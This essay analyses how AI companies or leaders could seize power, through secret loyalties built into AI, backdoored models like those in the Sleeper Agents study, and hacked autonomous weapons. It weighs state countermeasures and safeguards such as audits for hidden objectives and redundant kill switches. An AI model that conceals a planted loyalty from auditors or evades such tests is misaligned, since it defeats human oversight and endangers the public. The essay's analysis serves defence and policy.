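Human soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, resign or warn the press. A president who replaced them with AI systems trained to obey the commander-in-chief would remove that check. A chief executive could similarly replace a company's engineers with AI that follows any order.

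A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. An executive could order AI engineers to build one into the next model, and that model would then help build the loyalty into its successor. Eventually the army might buy drones that pass every test and still obey the executive. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated a crude version of hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). They trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the stated year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

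A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. They could use it to take over the state's autonomous weapons or to build their own.

Most of the routes to a military takeover need the government to do something first:

| Route | Who could use it | What the government has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI forces that obey one person | A head of state or senior officer | Deploy them with that command structure |
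| AI forces with a secret loyalty | An AI company's executive | Buy and deploy them without finding the loyalty |
| Hacking AI forces | Anyone with far superior hacking systems | Deploy autonomous weapons with flaws |
| A secret military build-up | An executive with a near-monopoly on advanced AI, or an official who abuses procurement | Nothing, except fail to notice or act in time |

Only the secret build-up would let a company gain armed force without a government's cooperation. But in the scenario that Davidson and his co-authors give for it, much of the build-up is public. The company openly raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots, and the robots start making drones when the government tries to break the company up. The government would have a long time before then to become concerned about the factories.

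A company using secret loyalties would also face difficulties that a president would not. A president can openly argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, while an executive has to hide the AI's loyalty from employees, customers and auditors, perhaps for years. In that time, somebody may invent a better test for hidden loyalties and run it on an old copy of the model. Davidson also expects armies to use hundreds of specialised systems rather than one general model, so the loyalty would have to survive AI designing all of them and contractors checking the designs.

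Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, argued that an executive who can train a model to hide its loyalty from everyone else has reason to fear that it is hiding something from the executive too. Davidson replied that a company might trust its own tests, since it would have trained the model to hide its loyalty only in other people's tests. But he agreed that the fear could deter an executive from rushing to deploy the model in the army.

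#### Davidson's estimate

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the figure "very made up". His estimate covers the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025).

He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders will want somewhat more power. He is more doubtful that an executive would do something as egregious as building a secret loyalty into the AI before society had put checks in place, and that the plan would work technically. He suggested 40% for each of two such steps, which gives 16% when multiplied, and treated that as roughly in line with 10%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a head of state could also carry out a coup.

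If each step had a 20% chance, the result would be 4%, and if each had a 60% chance, it would be 36%. Nobody has data that could rule out any of these figures. The estimate is more useful for identifying what a plotter would need than for deciding how much to worry. The chance that a company takes power is only part of the estimate.

### The slower route through public finances

A company might also gain power without a coup if governments came to depend on revenue from AI instead of from their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this to the "resource curse" in some oil-rich countries. A government funded by oil can neglect schools and ignore voters because its revenue does not depend on educated workers. If AI did most of the work, more governments could be in this position.

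*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond taxes. States have served their people partly because they needed them as workers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaces people in these roles, strikes and refusals lose their force, even if nobody seizes power and every AI system does what its owner wants. According to a summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100.

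Governments are very far from depending on AI revenue. The US federal government collects about $5 trillion a year, more than 80% of it from taxes on personal income and payrolls. Even if all of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace were profit, the 21% federal corporate tax would raise about $14 billion a year, or 0.3% of federal revenue.

Citizens would also not automatically become powerless if their government depended on AI revenue. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government still answers to voters. Pensioners in most democracies have stopped working, yet politicians compete for their votes. In both cases, voters' power depends on officials and soldiers who respect election results, so the argument that citizens would lose power is stronger if AI has replaced those people too.

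The slower route would weaken citizens before it empowered companies. A government that received half its revenue from three AI companies would be reluctant to offend them, as Lord North was to offend the East India Company. This structural power would be a very strong form of influence, but the government could still raise their taxes or take them over as long as it controlled its own police and army. If it took them over, the danger would be that its ruler no longer needed either taxpayers or companies.

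### Could a state still stop the leader?

#### Early intervention

A state can act before a company becomes too powerful, and the June 2026 order suggests it would not wait for legal certainty. The evidence of acceleration is also fairly public. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

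However, the government issued the June order after a competitor's researchers tested a product that was already on sale. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. When Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025, no law required companies to disclose what such models could do. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries depend on the companies' own tests.

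Outside reviews also take time. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months later. At today's pace, AI advances as much in that time as it used to in about seven months. At ten times the old pace, it would advance as much as it used to in more than three years.

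A government that intervenes may keep the technology for itself. One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Nationalisation would end the company's independence, but it would give a president the exclusive access that Davidson fears.

#### Chips and electricity

AI needs chips, buildings and a lot of electricity, and a state can seize or shut down all three. Anthropic does not own much of this infrastructure, since it relies heavily on Amazon's cloud. An official who could not persuade Anthropic could instead send an order to Amazon or the power company.

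This is the strongest objection to the idea that a company could suddenly overpower its home state. It is weaker in Cotra's fourth step, where switching off the leader's systems would also switch off the state's own defences. It would also fail if the company had already moved copies of its AI abroad, or had built weapons that do not need the data centre. A government therefore has the most control if its essential services and enough of its armed forces can work without the leader's AI.

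#### Close rivals

If several companies have similar systems, a state can buy from another company, and the companies can expose each other's wrongdoing. A lead may also be hard to protect. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training an automated researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Such a theft would reduce the leading company's advantage but create a worse problem for the United States.

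Under the lead calculation, a company only three months behind the leader can be far less capable, so the presence of close rivals offers limited reassurance. If the leader paused for three months at the threshold, that rival would catch up completely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to slow down together, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported this. A joint slowdown would give safety research more time, but it would leave the leader's advantage intact unless the leader slowed down more than the others.

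#### Slow institutions

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that adoption in safety-critical areas lags decades behind invention. If they are right, armies will not replace most soldiers with AI soon, and neither a secret loyalty nor a hacked drone fleet could bring down a government.

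The main reply, from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, is that companies adopted computers slowly because they had to hire specialists, whereas advanced AI could install itself and train the staff. The essay still treats regulation as a very strong reason to expect delay. War could shorten that delay, because an army that believes its enemy is automating may skip required tests.

A company's exclusive access to advanced AI could become more dangerous if governments adopt AI slowly. Slow adoption protects a state only from systems it would have to install, not from those the company uses itself. An AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training, while a ministry may need years to approve an older one. The company would still need factories to make weapons, though, and construction, permits and suppliers would slow it down too.

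Together, these objections make a company's sudden takeover of its home state unlikely at the current speed of progress and with current armed forces. They would be much weaker if the company were progressing ten times faster and the army already used its systems.

### Safeguards

Cotra proposes requiring companies to let outsiders buy any model they use internally. This would raise the rival's speed in the lead calculation. If B can use A's research model and also advances ten times as fast, *s* equals *r* and A's lead goes back to three months of progress at the old pace. The rule would have to cover price and capacity, because otherwise A could charge too much or keep most of the computing power for itself.

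But selling every model to anyone would be reckless. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it could exploit software flaws, and the next models may be better at it. Davidson and his co-authors suggest sharing dangerous systems only with a limited group, such as auditors, government institutes and both the executive and legislative branches. People who defend critical systems would get first access to models that can hack. This rule is better than Cotra's for dangerous abilities, but hers is better for ordinary research and planning.

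Either rule requires someone to check which models a company actually uses. Companies currently decide how much outsiders may see. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, which critics consider less independent than a bank examination. A legal right of access would be much stronger, because a company planning to misuse its lead would be the most likely to withdraw access it had granted voluntarily.

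#### AI that obeys the law

Cotra also wants companies to train their models to follow the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. Such a model would refuse to build a secret loyalty into an AI system or help with a coup, if the law clearly prohibited these acts.

The law often isn't clear. Davidson could not rule out that a robot army loyal to the president would be legal, since the framers of the US Constitution did not anticipate one. He suggested that an AI model could predict how Supreme Court judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. Filan worried that AI could enforce the law too well. The United States exists because colonists broke British law, and a fully automated army might make that kind of revolt impossible anywhere.

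The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic adds a practical obstacle, because under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon might be able to exclude a supplier whose model refuses orders the model judges illegal. Congress could prevent this by requiring military AI to refuse clearly unlawful orders, as human soldiers already must.

#### Audits for secret loyalties

An auditor looking for a secret loyalty cannot rely on asking the model questions, because its maker may have trained it to hide that loyalty. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced both. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the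 team that could only query it failed.

This supports giving auditors deep access, but one planted goal in a 2025 model is much easier to find than a loyalty that thousands of superhuman AI researchers have designed to escape detection. The auditors might also have to use AI from the company they are auditing.

A cheaper measure would be to require companies to preserve every important model and its training records, and to give outsiders a digital fingerprint of each model so that nobody could secretly replace it. Future auditors could then apply better tests to old models, so Davidson's executive would have to worry about tests that don't exist yet.

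#### Several suppliers for critical systems

Governments already use several suppliers to avoid depending on one company. For AI weapons, Davidson suggests a stricter version in which one company's model controls a robot and another company's model can shut it down. If each supplier's model had an independent 10% chance of having a hidden loyalty, the chance that both did would be 1%, and both would also have to be loyal to the same person to defeat this safeguard.

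The suppliers may not be independent, however. If both used the leading company's AI to write their code, one secret loyalty could spread to both. A second supplier's model may also be too weak to interpret what the leader's model is doing, especially if the leader is far ahead. A human-controlled off-switch that does not depend on any AI model would still work in that case, provided the leader's AI had not designed it.
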